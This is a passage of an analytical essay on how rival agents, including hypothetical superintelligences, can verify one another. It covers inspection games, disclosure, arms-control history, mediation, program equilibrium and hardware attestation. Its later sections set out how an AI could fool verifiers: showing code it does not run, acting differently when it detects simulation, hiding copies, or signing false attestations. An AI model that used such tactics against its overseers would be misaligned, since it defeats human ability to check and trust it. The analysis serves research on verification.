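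### False reports and jammed sensors

An agent that discovers a rival's spy may do better by feeding it information than by removing it, because the rival trusts the spy more than the agent's own announcements. Ho, who analyses manipulated spies, repeats an unproven theory that before the 2003 Iraq war, Saddam Hussein sent out false defectors with lurid stories about his weapons, hoping that inspectors would disprove them and embarrass the American government. If the theory is true, the plan failed badly.

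The target may also jam the spy's sensors. *Deterrence Games and the Disruption of Information* (Ma, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2023) studies an agent that may secretly build a weapon and a stronger rival that may strike if its spying system detects one. The agent may be able to turn that system's output into random noise, and the rival doesn't know whether the agent can.

As with the sensor that A might control, the possibility of jamming makes an all-clear less reassuring. Ma and colleagues found that a rival that worries more about jamming strikes more readily, sometimes at agents that have built nothing. This can leave everyone worse off, including the agents that can jam. More accurate intelligence helps both sides, because the rival strikes less. Yet an agent is still better off with a jammer than without one, so it would have trouble convincing anyone that it had given its jammer up. This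 result depends on the jammer being secret. In a related model by Biran, Ma and Tauman (2019), both sides know how good the jammer is, and a better one lowers its owner's payoff.

Secrecy matters to the spy as well. Wang describes a 2014 paper by Barrachina and colleagues in which a company spies on a monopolist before deciding whether to enter its market. If both companies know how accurate the spying is, the monopolist benefits from being spied on, and more so when the spying is more accurate. If only the spy knows, greater accuracy helps the spy.

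Using several sources makes deception harder only if their errors are independent. Suppose B is equally likely to be strong or weak, and three sources that are each right 80 percent of the time all report that it is weak. If their errors are independent, the probability that B is weak is about 98 percent. If all three are repeating the same defector's story, the probability is only 80 percent. An agent can look for independent evidence in different physical traces of the same activity, such as heat, movements of raw materials and radio traffic. A deceiver that has a 70 percent chance of faking each of five traces would have only a 17 percent chance of faking them all. But if the observer processes all the evidence with the same software, the deceiver may need to corrupt only that software.

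### Inspections

An agreement can give each side the right to inspect the other. Inspections are expensive and intrusive, so the inspector wants to make as few as possible. Researchers use inspection games to work out how few are enough.

Suppose B gains 1 by cheating if A doesn't inspect and loses 4 if A catches it. A loses 1 whenever it inspects, but an inspection always catches cheating in time to prevent harm. If B cheats and A doesn't inspect, A loses 50. The two sides can't both behave predictably in equilibrium. If B never cheated, A would stop inspecting, and B would start to cheat. If B always cheated, A would always inspect, and B would stop.

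In equilibrium, each side randomizes so that the other is indifferent between its two options. If A inspects with probability i, B expects (1 − i) − 4i from cheating and 0 from honesty, and these are equal when i is 1/5. If B cheats with probability q, A expects to lose 50q by not inspecting and 1 by inspecting, and these are equal when q is 2 percent. A therefore inspects one time in five, B cheats one time in fifty, and A's average loss is 1.

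A harsher penalty does not reduce cheating. If B loses 9 when caught, A needs to inspect only one time in ten, but B still cheats 2 percent of the time, because that rate depends only on A's payoffs. Reducing A's loss from each inspection to 0.5 lowers B's cheating to 1 percent of the time.

A does much better if it can commit to a slightly higher inspection rate. At 21 percent, cheating is worth 0.79 − 0.84 = −0.05 to B, so B never cheats. A's average loss falls from 1 to 0.21, even though it inspects more often. The mathematician Michael Maschler studied this idea, called inspector leadership, in 1966. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) shows that committing to exactly one fifth is enough in equilibrium. B is indifferent between cheating and complying at that rate, but if it cheated, A could deter it by choosing a slightly higher rate.

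A's commitment to inspect has to be real. Once B is honest, each inspection lowers A's payoff by 1 and finds nothing, so A is tempted to stop inspecting. If B expects A to stop, it goes back to cheating. Von Stengel's inspector uses a roulette wheel whose odds B can check. Two superintelligences would need a source of random numbers that neither can predict or influence. If B could predict the numbers, it would cheat only on days without an inspection.

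A treaty might instead allow a fixed number of inspections, in which case B knows how many remain. Suppose A has one inspection to use in four periods, and B gains 1 from a single successful violation and loses 4 if caught. If A used the inspection in the first period, B could cheat safely in the second. Under von Stengel's formula, A inspects with probability 1/8 in the first period, then 1/7 and 1/6 in the next two if it still has the inspection, so it saves the inspection for the last period with probability 5/8. If A commits to this schedule, B behaves honestly while the inspection remains and cheats once A has used it. B gets that chance with probability 3/8. A doesn't need to know whether B has already cheated in periods without an inspection, because A's best schedule is the same either way.

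A deceiver can also make inspections less reliable. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys models in which the inspected side can falsify the data that inspectors use. If B can hide its cheating from half of A's inspections, A must inspect 40 percent of the time instead of 20 percent to deter B.

False alarms raise the required inspection rate again because they make honesty less attractive. If one in ten inspections of an honest B wrongly finds cheating and B receives the full penalty, A must inspect about 48 percent of the time. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, worked out what strategy an inspector should commit to when false alarms are possible.

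Even without false alarms, if B can hide its cheating from more than four in five inspections, it will cheat no matter how often A inspects. A would then need a harsher penalty. If inspections detect only one violation in ten, B must lose at least 9 when caught, and A must be strong enough to impose that loss.

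## Why would an agent that wants a deal refuse inspection?

Inspections can deter cheating only if B lets A's inspectors in. It seems an honest B should welcome them, because it has nothing to hide and would gain from A's trust. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a paper in 1981 about sellers who know the quality of their goods. Their argument implies the stronger conclusion that B will reveal everything even if it would rather not.

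### Silence as bad news

The argument applies to verifiable disclosure, in which an agent can reveal or withhold private information but can't falsify it. Suppose B's chance of winning a fight is 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7, each equally likely, and A always offers B a share equal to A's estimate of that chance. B can prove its true chance without using any resources, or it can say nothing.

If A treated a silent B as average, it would offer 0.5, and a B with a chance of 0.6 or 0.7 would do better by showing its proof. Silence would then mean that B's chance was 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5, which averages 0.4, so a B with 0.5 would show its proof too. This would lower the average among the silent to 0.35, so a B with 0.4 would also show its proof. Only the weakest B would have no reason to do so, and A could therefore infer that a silent B's chance was 0.3. Economists call this unraveling. If unraveling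 always happened, the ability to prove one's strength would be enough to prevent the wars that come from private information.

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, review several conditions under which it fails. For example, A may not know whether B can prove anything. If half of all agents have no means of proof, whatever their strength, a silent B may be one of them. A B that could prove a chance of 0.3 or 0.4 then keeps quiet, because A's estimate for a silent B is about 0.46. Two agents from different civilisations could easily be this unsure of what the other can prove.

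Disclosure may also use up resources. If it takes 0.12 from B's payoff, a B with a chance of 0.4 won't disclose to distinguish itself from one with a chance of 0.3, so at least the two weakest types stay silent.

Unraveling also depends on the agents roughly agreeing on what counts as good news. Hagenbach and colleagues proved that full disclosure is guaranteed if there is no cycle of types that each want to pass for the next. The guarantee doesn't apply when a weak agent wants to look strong to get better terms and a strong agent wants to look weak because it plans a surprise attack, since each wants to pass for the other.

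Agents may not offer proof even when it is free and reliable. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022), an earlier version of the same work, discusses a contest in which two firms spend money to win a prize. The bigger spender wins, and neither gets its money back. Each firm's value for the prize is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only that firm knows it. In one equilibrium, a firm with value s spends s²/2 and neither firm reveals its value. A firm with a value of 0.8 spends 0.32 and wins 80 percent of the time, so its expected profit is 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.32 = 0.32. If both firms revealed their values and the one with the lower value spent nothing, the other could win with a token payment, and the firm with a value of 0.8 would expect a profit of nearly 0.64.

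### The weak point

In DiGiovanni and Clifton's main example, disclosure also carries a risk. Suppose B wins a fight with probability 0.7 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Fighting is then worth 0.6 to a strong B and 0.2 to a weak one. A thinks there is a 20 percent chance that B is strong and makes a single offer.

If A offers 0.6, B accepts whatever its type, and A keeps 0.4. If A offers 0.2, a weak B accepts and a strong B fights, which is worth 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to A. A then expects

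0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68,

so it makes the low offer. It would do so as long as it thought the chance of a strong B was below two thirds.

A strong B could invite inspectors to see its army. A would then offer 0.6, which is exactly what fighting is worth to B, so A would get the whole benefit of avoiding the war. B would therefore be indifferent between allowing inspection and refusing it.

Suppose B also has a weak point in one of two places, and inspectors who assess its army will find out which. If A launches a surprise attack on the right place, A gains 0.05 and B loses 0.15, but if A attacks the wrong place, A loses 0.1. A won't attack on a guess, because it would lose 0.025 on average. But after an inspection, A would offer B 0.6 and also attack the weak point, leaving B with 0.45. A strong B therefore keeps the inspectors out, receives the low offer and fights.

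A can't infer weakness from the refusal, since a strong B refuses too. A's estimate stays at 20 percent, and the two agents fight whenever B is strong. Both would have preferred an honest inspection and then a settlement, and B might well be a peaceful agent that would have kept any agreement.

### Disclosure with conditions attached

Conditional disclosure solves the problem by letting B reveal itself only if A has already committed to how it will use what it learns. Suppose A binds itself to give B 0.65 if B proves to be strong, and never to attack the weak point. A strong B then gets 0.65 instead of the 0.6 it expects from fighting. A gets 0.35 instead of 0.2 when B is strong, and a weak B still gets 0.2, so A's average rises from 0.68 to 0.71.

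DiGiovanni and Clifton proved a general version of this, similar to the folk theorems for repeated games. Each agent submits a device that examines the other agents' devices, then chooses the agent's actions and decides whether to reveal its type. In equilibrium, the agents can reach any feasible set of average payoffs that gives each agent, whatever its type, at least as much as it could secure if the others joined forces to hold its payoff down without revealing their private information. No equilibrium can give an agent less than this.

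In the theorem's proof, if all the devices match the agreed ones, the agents reveal their types to each other and carry out the settlement for those types. If one agent submits anything else, the others punish it without revealing their types, because an agent that knew those types could prepare for them and might suffer less. In an older proposal by Peters and Szentes, devices reveal their owner's type unconditionally, which leaves the punisher open to exploitation and supports fewer agreements.

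Fey and Ramsay's impossibility results do not apply to the theorem because a weak agent can no longer pass for a strong one. Those results came from incentive compatibility, the requirement that honest reports be worthwhile for the agents making them. In 2013, the economist Françoise Forges extended Kalai and colleagues' theorem on conditional commitments to agents that have secrets but cannot prove them, and the same requirement still limited what those agents could achieve. Conditional disclosure removes the requirement because the settlement depends on the type an agent has proved. An agent that refuses to prove anything is treated as having broken the agreement, and the others punish it.

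The difference is large in the earlier example, where each agent was strong or weak with equal probability and a strong agent beat a weak one 80 percent of the time. No procedure could guarantee peace if the cost of fighting was below 0.15. Now suppose the cost is only 0.05 and the agents agree to disclose their strength and divide the prize according to their odds of winning. A strong agent expects 0.65 from the agreement and 0.6 from fighting, and a weak one expects 0.35 and 0.3. Both types accept, and they would however small the cost.

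This result holds only if commitments are binding and no agent can fake its disclosures, even one that has spent years preparing forgeries. Once A knows where B's weak point is, attacking it gains A 0.05, and A will still know the location if the treaty later breaks down. If an agent can't be trusted to keep a peace treaty, it may be no easier to trust it not to exploit what it learns from an inspection.

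The agents must also settle on the same agreement. In the weak-point example, a strong B prefers a deal to a fight if B's share is above 0.6, and A does if B's share is below 0.8. If A's device will accept only a share of 0.62 for B, and B's device only 0.75, the agents fight even though both were designed to avoid it. DiGiovanni and Clifton admit that their theorem doesn't select among efficient agreements, several of which might seem fair.

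They regard the framework as an ideal standard, since neither human institutions nor present AI systems have the transparency or powers of commitment it requires. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) is more sceptical of conditional commitments in general. It objects that agents would have to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical, and that different agents' commitments may be incompatible. Revealing source code could also expose many more weak points than inspecting an army would, particularly if the agent is a neural network whose parts nobody can separate.

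### When inspectors see too much

States have long faced a similar problem in arms control. Coe and Vaynman (2019) begin *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* by observing that arms races are as puzzling as wars. Two rivals that both build weapons could have kept the same balance of power more cheaply by agreeing not to, yet such agreements are rare. Coe and Vaynman think the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete, because a state that wants to prove it isn't arming can open its territory to inspectors.

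In their model, B may build weapons and A may inspect. For an agreement to hold, inspections must be thorough enough to deter B from cheating, but A must not learn so much about B's defences that it would rather attack than keep the agreement.

A simplified version with a prize worth 1 shows how these can conflict. Suppose that B will cheat unless the chance of detection is at least 75 percent, and that B could get 0.45 by throwing the inspectors out and arming openly. B will then accept no agreement that gives A more than 0.55. Attacking is worth 0.4 to A without inspections, and what the inspectors learn makes it worth more. If inspections this thorough raise the value of an attack to 0.475, an agreement is possible, but if they raise it to 0.625, A would break any agreement that B could accept. Less thorough inspections would be safe for B but would not deter it from cheating.

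Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections showed A only whether B was cheating, some agreement would always be possible, no matter how tempting cheating was. With perfect detection, a cheat would be no better off than without an agreement, and an agreement saves both sides the cost of an arms race.

The severity of the trade-off depends on what else the inspectors will see. Plants that produce nuclear material are large, few and slow, so inspectors can check a ban on production by visiting only a few places. Checking a ban on turning the material into weapons would be much more intrusive, because a state could do that work quickly at almost any military base, and it looks like ordinary explosives testing. Inspections are also more dangerous for a secretive government than for one whose newspapers already report on its army and economy.

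#### Iraq, warships and missiles

A clear case is Iraq between the Gulf War and the American invasion of 2003. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. During the same years, the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein. American intelligence had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. The Special Security Office, which hid Iraq's weapons programmes, was also responsible for Saddam's personal safety. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to this agency's sites or to his palaces. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

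American officials took Iraq's refusals as evidence that it was hiding weapons, although some intelligence analysts pointed to the regime's fears for its security. The officials' reasoning followed the unraveling argument, and it led them to the wrong conclusion because they overlooked how disclosure would harm Saddam.

Coe and Vaynman claim that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war. The record of obstructed visits is good evidence that Saddam feared the inspectors, but weaker evidence that full inspections would have prevented the war, because it can't show that the United States would have left him in power once it was sure he had no weapons.

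Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships but not their armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so other countries could monitor construction through spies and newspapers, without inspectors. A country could convert civilian aircraft factories to military production quickly, so any limit on aircraft would have required inspecting the factories. Britain objected to such inspections, partly because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. It had promised under the Locarno treaty to defend France against Germany, and it worried that the French would stop relying on this promise if they saw what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". The Americans feared that inspections would reveal too much to Japan about their defences in the Philippines.

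During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each superpower could count by satellite without the other's help. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of land-based missiles, was an exception because mobile launchers could evade satellites by moving at night. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it couldn't accept its own proposal because such inspections would have exposed its stealth technology and radar. The final treaty provided for narrower inspections. At one production site, a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type, but didn't reveal the technical details of permitted missiles made there.

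The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 percent of all military spending in the past two centuries. This shows how much was at stake, but not how much of the spending the trade-off caused. It is also hard to measure how severe leaders thought the trade-off was without looking at whether they eventually signed. Soviet leaders became willing to accept inspections during a period of political change, after deciding that their generals were mainly hiding waste and incompetence. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), gives such change a larger role. According to New Books Network, it argues that uncertainty caused by new leaders or social unrest can make arms control possible. The difference between warships and aircraft is more convincing evidence, because the same governments negotiated over both in the same years.

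For superintelligent agents, the severity of the trade-off would again depend on whether inspecting one secret exposes others. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) are hopeful about verification between human states that might race to build such agents. They argue that a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and be separate from the wider economy, which are the conditions under which verification has worked before. That separation is doubtful as long as companies develop their most capable models to sell them. Inspecting the agent itself could be even more dangerous, because an inspector who can tell from its code what it wants may also learn how to deceive it.

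### Proving one fact and nothing else

Most of this danger would go away if inspection revealed only the disputed fact. If B could prove that it was strong without revealing where its weak point was, A would offer it 0.6, and a strong B would have nothing to fear from inspection. DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that conditional disclosure would then be unnecessary. The missile sensor limited what it revealed in a similar way, using fairly simple equipment.

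Cryptographers have a more powerful method, the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a listener that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak applied it to nuclear warheads. Inspectors who supervise disarmament need to know that an object is a real warhead, not a dummy, but no government will let them see how its warheads work.

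They explained the idea with marbles. Alice has two cups and wants to convince Bob that they contain the same number of marbles, without telling him how many. Suppose each contains 30. She secretly puts 70 marbles in each of two buckets. Bob decides which cup to pour into which bucket, then counts the contents of both. He finds 100 in each, whatever number Alice started with, so he learns nothing about the cups except that they match. If the cups held 30 and 40, Alice could prepare buckets with 70 and 60, but half the time Bob would choose the pairing that gives 90 and 110. After five rounds, her chance of avoiding detection would be 1 in 32.

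With warheads, neutrons replace the marbles. The inspectors send a beam through the object, and detectors on the far side count the neutrons that get through, which would normally produce a picture of the inside. The host country secretly loads each detector beforehand with the count needed to reach a fixed total if the object is genuine. The inspectors choose at random which set of detectors to use with a warhead they trust and which to use with the object they are testing. If the two objects match, every detector reaches the same total, apart from random variation, and the picture is blank. If they differ, part of the picture appears, so only a host that cheats risks exposing its design.

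Philippe, Goldston, Glaser and d'Errico tested the method in 2016 on arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes, and the detectors distinguished matching arrangements from non-matching ones. In 2018 Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian tested a related approach that uses gamma rays and a metal foil whose composition only the host knows. It distinguished mock warheads from hoaxes made with the wrong materials. These experiments show that the physics works in a laboratory, with objects that contain no secrets and hosts that aren't really trying to cheat.

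The method also needs a genuine warhead for comparison. Inspectors might take one at random from a missile on active duty, on the theory that a country wouldn't arm its own missiles with dummies. And the method can't find warheads that the host hasn't declared.

A superintelligent B might use the same idea to prove that it has at least a certain number of weapons, or that a factory doesn't make a particular machine. Proving that it is peaceful would be harder, because A has no trusted example of a peaceful mind to compare it with, and the two would first have to define "peaceful" precisely enough to test. Zero-knowledge proofs also don't help when revealing the disputed fact is itself dangerous. Britain wanted to hide from the French how little war material it had, and no method of checking its stocks could have kept that secret.

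### A mediator who keeps secrets

An agent might tell a third party secrets that it wouldn't trust its rival with. Coe and Vaynman suggest a monitor that inspects everything and reports only whether a state is complying. A mediator can also use both sides' secrets to propose terms. The mediator in *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) cannot enforce its proposals, and neither side has to prove anything. The mediator helps by controlling how much each side can infer about the other.

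Take the example with strong and weak agents again, with war reducing each side's payoff by 0.1, but suppose that 60 percent of agents are strong. A strong agent gets 0.7 from fighting a weak one and 0.4 from fighting another strong one. If the agents announce their strength openly, as before, two that both claim to be strong must now fight five times out of six, as decided by a shared lottery, to deter bluffing. The lowest overall risk of war they can achieve this way is 0.36 × 5/6, or 30 percent.

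Now each agent privately tells the mediator its strength. If both are weak, the mediator proposes an even split. If one is strong and the other weak, two thirds of the time the mediator proposes 0.7 for the strong agent and 0.3 for the weak one, and otherwise it proposes an even split. If both are strong, it proposes an even split four times out of nine, and otherwise it makes no proposal and they fight.

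A strong agent would never accept half if it knew that its rival was weak. But when the mediator proposes an even split, there is a two-thirds chance that the rival is strong as well. Fighting is then worth

2/3 × 0.4 + 1/3 × 0.7 = 0.5,

so the strong agent may as well accept. A weak agent gets 0.42 on average by telling the mediator the truth and the same by lying, so it has no reason to lie. The risk of war falls to 0.36 × 5/9, or 20 percent.

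An arbitrator with the power to enforce its decisions couldn't lower the risk further in this example if the agents could still refuse arbitration. This agrees with the main finding of Hörner and colleagues, that a mediator can do as well as an arbitrator by not revealing to a strong side that its opponent is weak. Simple forms of direct talks can't achieve this because they aren't confidential.

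Mediation doesn't always help. In an earlier version, Horner, Morelli and Squintani (2010) found that it improves on direct talks when the conflict is intense or the sides know little about each other. If only half the agents in the example are strong, open announcements already reduce the risk of a fight to one in four, and a mediator can't lower it further. If at least two thirds are strong, all of them will accept an even split without any help.

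Mediation therefore only reduces the risk of war, whereas conditional disclosure could eliminate it if its assumptions held. But mediation requires much less of the agents, who don't have to prove anything or commit to accepting the mediator's proposals.

The agents have to trust the mediator, which holds both sides' secrets. A mediator secretly working for A could tell it when B was weak, and B would probably notice only after a long series of bad settlements, which it might not survive. The mediator must also follow its own rules. When both agents are strong, it knows they would accept an even split, and if it wants peace it will be tempted to propose one every time. But if weak agents expected that, they would all claim to be strong. Two superintelligences could build a mediator program that follows its rules exactly, but each would have to make sure the other hadn't hidden a back door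 in it.

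## Can an agent prove its intentions by showing its code?

If two agents could check a mediator program for back doors, they might be able to check each other the same way. An artificial agent is software, so a rival could copy and read it. If B could tell from A's code what A will do, B wouldn't need to know what A wants.

Game theorists study this idea with program games. Each player submits a program, which receives the other program's source code as input and chooses its player's action. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player would gain by submitting a different program.

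### A program that cooperates with its own copy

In a single round of the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Without access to each other's code, both defect.

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If B submits this program, A gets 2 by submitting the same one and at most 1 by submitting any other, because B's program would then defect. Both agents therefore cooperate, even though they play only once and can't punish each other later.

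In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld says that researchers have independently invented the idea several times since about 1984, and that the early papers all arrived at this program. The same idea can support many other deals. The agents can both use a program that follows any plan giving each of them at least 1, and that defects against any other program. For example, if B always cooperates and A cooperates only 60 percent of the time, A averages 2.4 and B averages 1.2.

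The equilibrium is also brittle. An extra space or a harmless comment in one of the programs is enough to make both defect, which is why *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) calls it "highly fragile". Two agents that can talk beforehand could agree on the exact text of a short program, but they can't make their whole minds identical if they developed separately.

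Looser comparisons of text are easy to exploit. In an early tournament between programs that could read each other's code, many entries searched their opponents' code for particular words. As Oesterheld remembers it, the winning program contained those words but defected.

### Cooperation by proof

A more robust program would respond to what its rival does, regardless of how the rival's code is written. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes one such program, FairBot, which searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. If its proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

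When two FairBots meet, this looks circular, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 gets around the problem. Let P be the statement that the two FairBots cooperate. Their code makes it easy to prove that

if P has a proof, then P is true,

because both programs would find the proof and cooperate. By Löb's theorem, a proof system that can establish this conditional about a statement can also prove the statement itself. P therefore has a proof, both programs find it, and they cooperate. (The theorem is surprising because one might expect a proof system to be able to show that all its proofs are reliable. It can do so only for statements that it can prove anyway.)

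FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or use somewhat different proof systems. A real program must eventually stop searching for proofs, but Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs that check only proofs up to a certain length. The two programs can have different limits and still cooperate if both limits are high enough.

The result depends heavily on what each program tries to prove. Suppose a program cooperates unless it can prove that its rival will defect. When two copies of it meet, Löb's theorem implies there is a proof that both defect, so they do, even though the program sounds more trusting than FairBot.

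*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a game between this trusting program and a FairBot with the same search limit. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout FairBot's code produces the trusting program. In the paper's proof system, the same swap turns any proof into another of equal length, so the two programs must take opposite actions when they meet. Since FairBot never cooperates with a defector, it defects and the trusting program cooperates, so FairBot scores 3 and the trusting program scores 0.

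An agent can therefore do badly by publishing code that cooperates unconditionally, because a rival then has no reason to cooperate in return. The 2014 work on FairBot also describes PrudentBot, which cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself but defects against a program that always cooperates.

### Cooperation by simulation

A program could run its rival's code and copy the result instead of proving what the rival will do. But if both programs do this, A's program runs B's, which runs A's, and so on forever.

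Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, found a simple way to end the loop. His program cooperates outright with a small probability, and otherwise does whatever its rival would do against it. Suppose that both agents submit this program and that the probability is 5 percent. One possible sequence is:

- A's program draws a random number that tells it to copy, so it simulates B's program.
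- The simulated B also draws "copy", so it simulates A's program.
- This second-level A draws "cooperate" and stops.
- The simulated B copies it and cooperates, and then A's real program copies the simulated B and cooperates.

The chain almost certainly ends with a program that cooperates outright. Every program above it copies that choice, so both agents cooperate. The chain contains 20 programs on average and more than 100 only about 0.6 percent of the time.

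If B submits a program that always defects, A's program still cooperates 5 percent of the time, so B averages 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.1. More generally, a program that cooperates with probability q gets

1.1 + 0.9q,

which is highest, at 2, when it always cooperates. Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. It also works with programs that use proofs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that Oesterheld's program and FairBot can form a cooperative equilibrium together.

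DiGiovanni and Clifton's devices for conditional disclosure, much like Tennenholtz's program, had to recognise each other exactly. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore extended Oesterheld's method to agents with private information, so that a program could reveal its owner's type to any other program that behaves suitably, regardless of that program's code.

### Is the code shown the code that runs?

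All these results are about the programs that actually choose the agents' actions. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) states that its results hold when each side can fully see the other's true operating procedures. If A shows B a peaceful program but runs a different one, B may correctly prove that the peaceful program would cooperate, and A may still attack.

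A reader asked DiGiovanni how an agent could tell a true copy of its rival from a fake. He replied that the question was important and that, to his knowledge, no papers on open-source game theory (another name for the study of program games) really discussed how to answer it.

Duclaux and colleagues have since studied what happens when programs get only partial information about each other. They prove that showing code doesn't change the possible equilibrium outcomes of the original game if each agent can change what its program does without changing anything its rival observes, and neither agent randomises its choice of program. In the prisoner's dilemma, both agents still defect.

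They also ran computer experiments with eight simple programs that received imperfect signals about their opponents. When the programs required at least 80 percent confidence that they faced a suitable partner, full cooperation became an equilibrium once the signals removed 48 percent of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity. When the programs required 50 percent confidence, removing 14 percent of the uncertainty was enough. When they required certainty, the signals had to remove all of it. These figures apply to a small set of programs and one type of signal. The signals were also always computed from the real programs, whereas a forger would choose its own.

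An imperfect check on authenticity can deter forgery. Suppose B detects a forgery with probability d, and both agents defect if it does. If A forges its code and defects, its average payoff is 3 − 2d. When d is more than one half, this is less than the 2 that A gets from honest cooperation. But if successfully betraying B were worth 30 instead of 3, B would need to detect more than 28 out of 29 forgeries to deter A.

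A can also mislead B with genuine code. It might show B the program that conducts its negotiations but not the part that controls its weapons. It might show B a complete and peaceful agent while other copies, or a more powerful version, run elsewhere. B would have to account even for copies that are switched off but scheduled to start on a certain date.

The code could also change after B has read it. In a program game, the programs act once and the game ends, but a treaty may have to last for millions of years. A's code could include a rule against rewriting itself, but this helps only if nothing outside the code, including A's other machines, can replace it.

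Simulation can also fail because an agent might recognise that it is being simulated. If B cooperates when A simulates it but defects in reality, Oesterheld's program copies the simulated B and cooperates, and B gets 3. His theorem excludes this by giving the simulated program exactly the same input as the real one. But a real agent also has memories, clocks and sensors, and A would have to imitate all of them convincingly. Duclaux and colleagues observe that tests deter bad behaviour only if the agent can't tell them from real situations, a problem that researchers already face with current AI models. If B's code is clear enough, A might avoid this problem by working out B's goals from the code without running it.

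### Checking the machine

A could let B read its code directly from the machine running it, instead of sending a copy. This makes it harder for A to simply swap in different code, but B must trust that the machine reports its memory accurately. A might have built it to show B one program while it runs another. B could bring its own instruments, but it would still need to verify that this machine controls A's factories and weapons. Nothing it finds there can show that A has no other machines. The inspection is also risky for A, because B could keep a copy of A and search it for weaknesses.

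Engineers already have a partial solution called remote attestation, in which a chip produces signed evidence of the software it is running. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains how this works on Nvidia's AI processors. The manufacturer builds a unique secret into each chip, and the chip combines it with measurements of its own basic software to create a signing key. Five certificates connect this key to the manufacturer. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the hardware signs a measurement of the software loaded at launch, so someone far away can verify what is running before trusting it.

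This can cover a neural network's weights, the numbers that largely determine its behaviour. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a service that stores the expected digest of each model file in advance, a short fingerprint that in practice changes if any part of the file does. The service loads the downloaded weights only if their digests match the stored ones. To prevent anyone from switching the files after the check, *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes checking the model on the same processor that will run it.

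Attestation can also protect the agent under inspection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes an arrangement in which both sides approve a testing program. The program lets the verifier test a model without reading its weights, then signs the results. The UK AI Security Institute has tried confidential testing of this kind in a pilot project with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

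The technology is improving quickly, but it covers much less than an entire superintelligent agent. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* described it as suitable for checking work on a single processor, but not for checking the training of the largest models, which uses hundreds or thousands of processors. By August, the Blackwell study was measuring systems that also protected the connections between several processors.

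The larger difficulty is whom to trust. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) lists what the evidence depends on: a sound hardware design, up-to-date reference values for the approved software, and the manufacturer's systems for confirming that a chip is genuine. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), these protections are meant to stop attacks by other software and don't necessarily stop someone who has physical control of the chip. That risk may be acceptable to a customer renting computers from a large cloud company. But a superintelligent agent would own its chips and might have designed them. If it knew their secret keys, it could sign any statement it liked.

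B could manufacture the chips itself, but then A would have to worry about what B had built into them. Even with chips that both sides trust, attestation proves only that a particular machine has loaded a particular file. B still has to work out what the file will do, and it learns nothing about A's other machines.

### A trusted host or a joint successor

Both agents could instead move onto computers that belong to a third party. This host could read their code, record every change and prevent unauthorised ones. The agents would have to trust the host to be honest and to resist takeover by either of them. A host strong enough to contain two superintelligences could probably enforce an ordinary treaty between them without the move. The host also could not vouch for anything the agents had left behind.

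A proposal from the 2017 discussion avoids some of these problems by making the old agents' code less important. To carry out the value handshake, the agents would agree on a design for a joint successor, build it in a place that both can watch, gradually transfer their resources to it, and then shut themselves down. A doesn't need to prove that the code it shows is its own, because both agents can watch the successor's code from the beginning. The participant who proposed this thought the agents could arrange the process so that any cheating would help the other side.

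Gradual transfer makes this more plausible. If each agent hands over 1 percent of its resources at a time, one that stops early gains at most about one instalment, and the successor can use everything transferred so far against it. Each agent must still trust its own sensors at the construction site and the tools that turn the design into a working machine. It must also understand the design well enough to notice a flaw the other has planted, which could be impossible if the other is much more capable.

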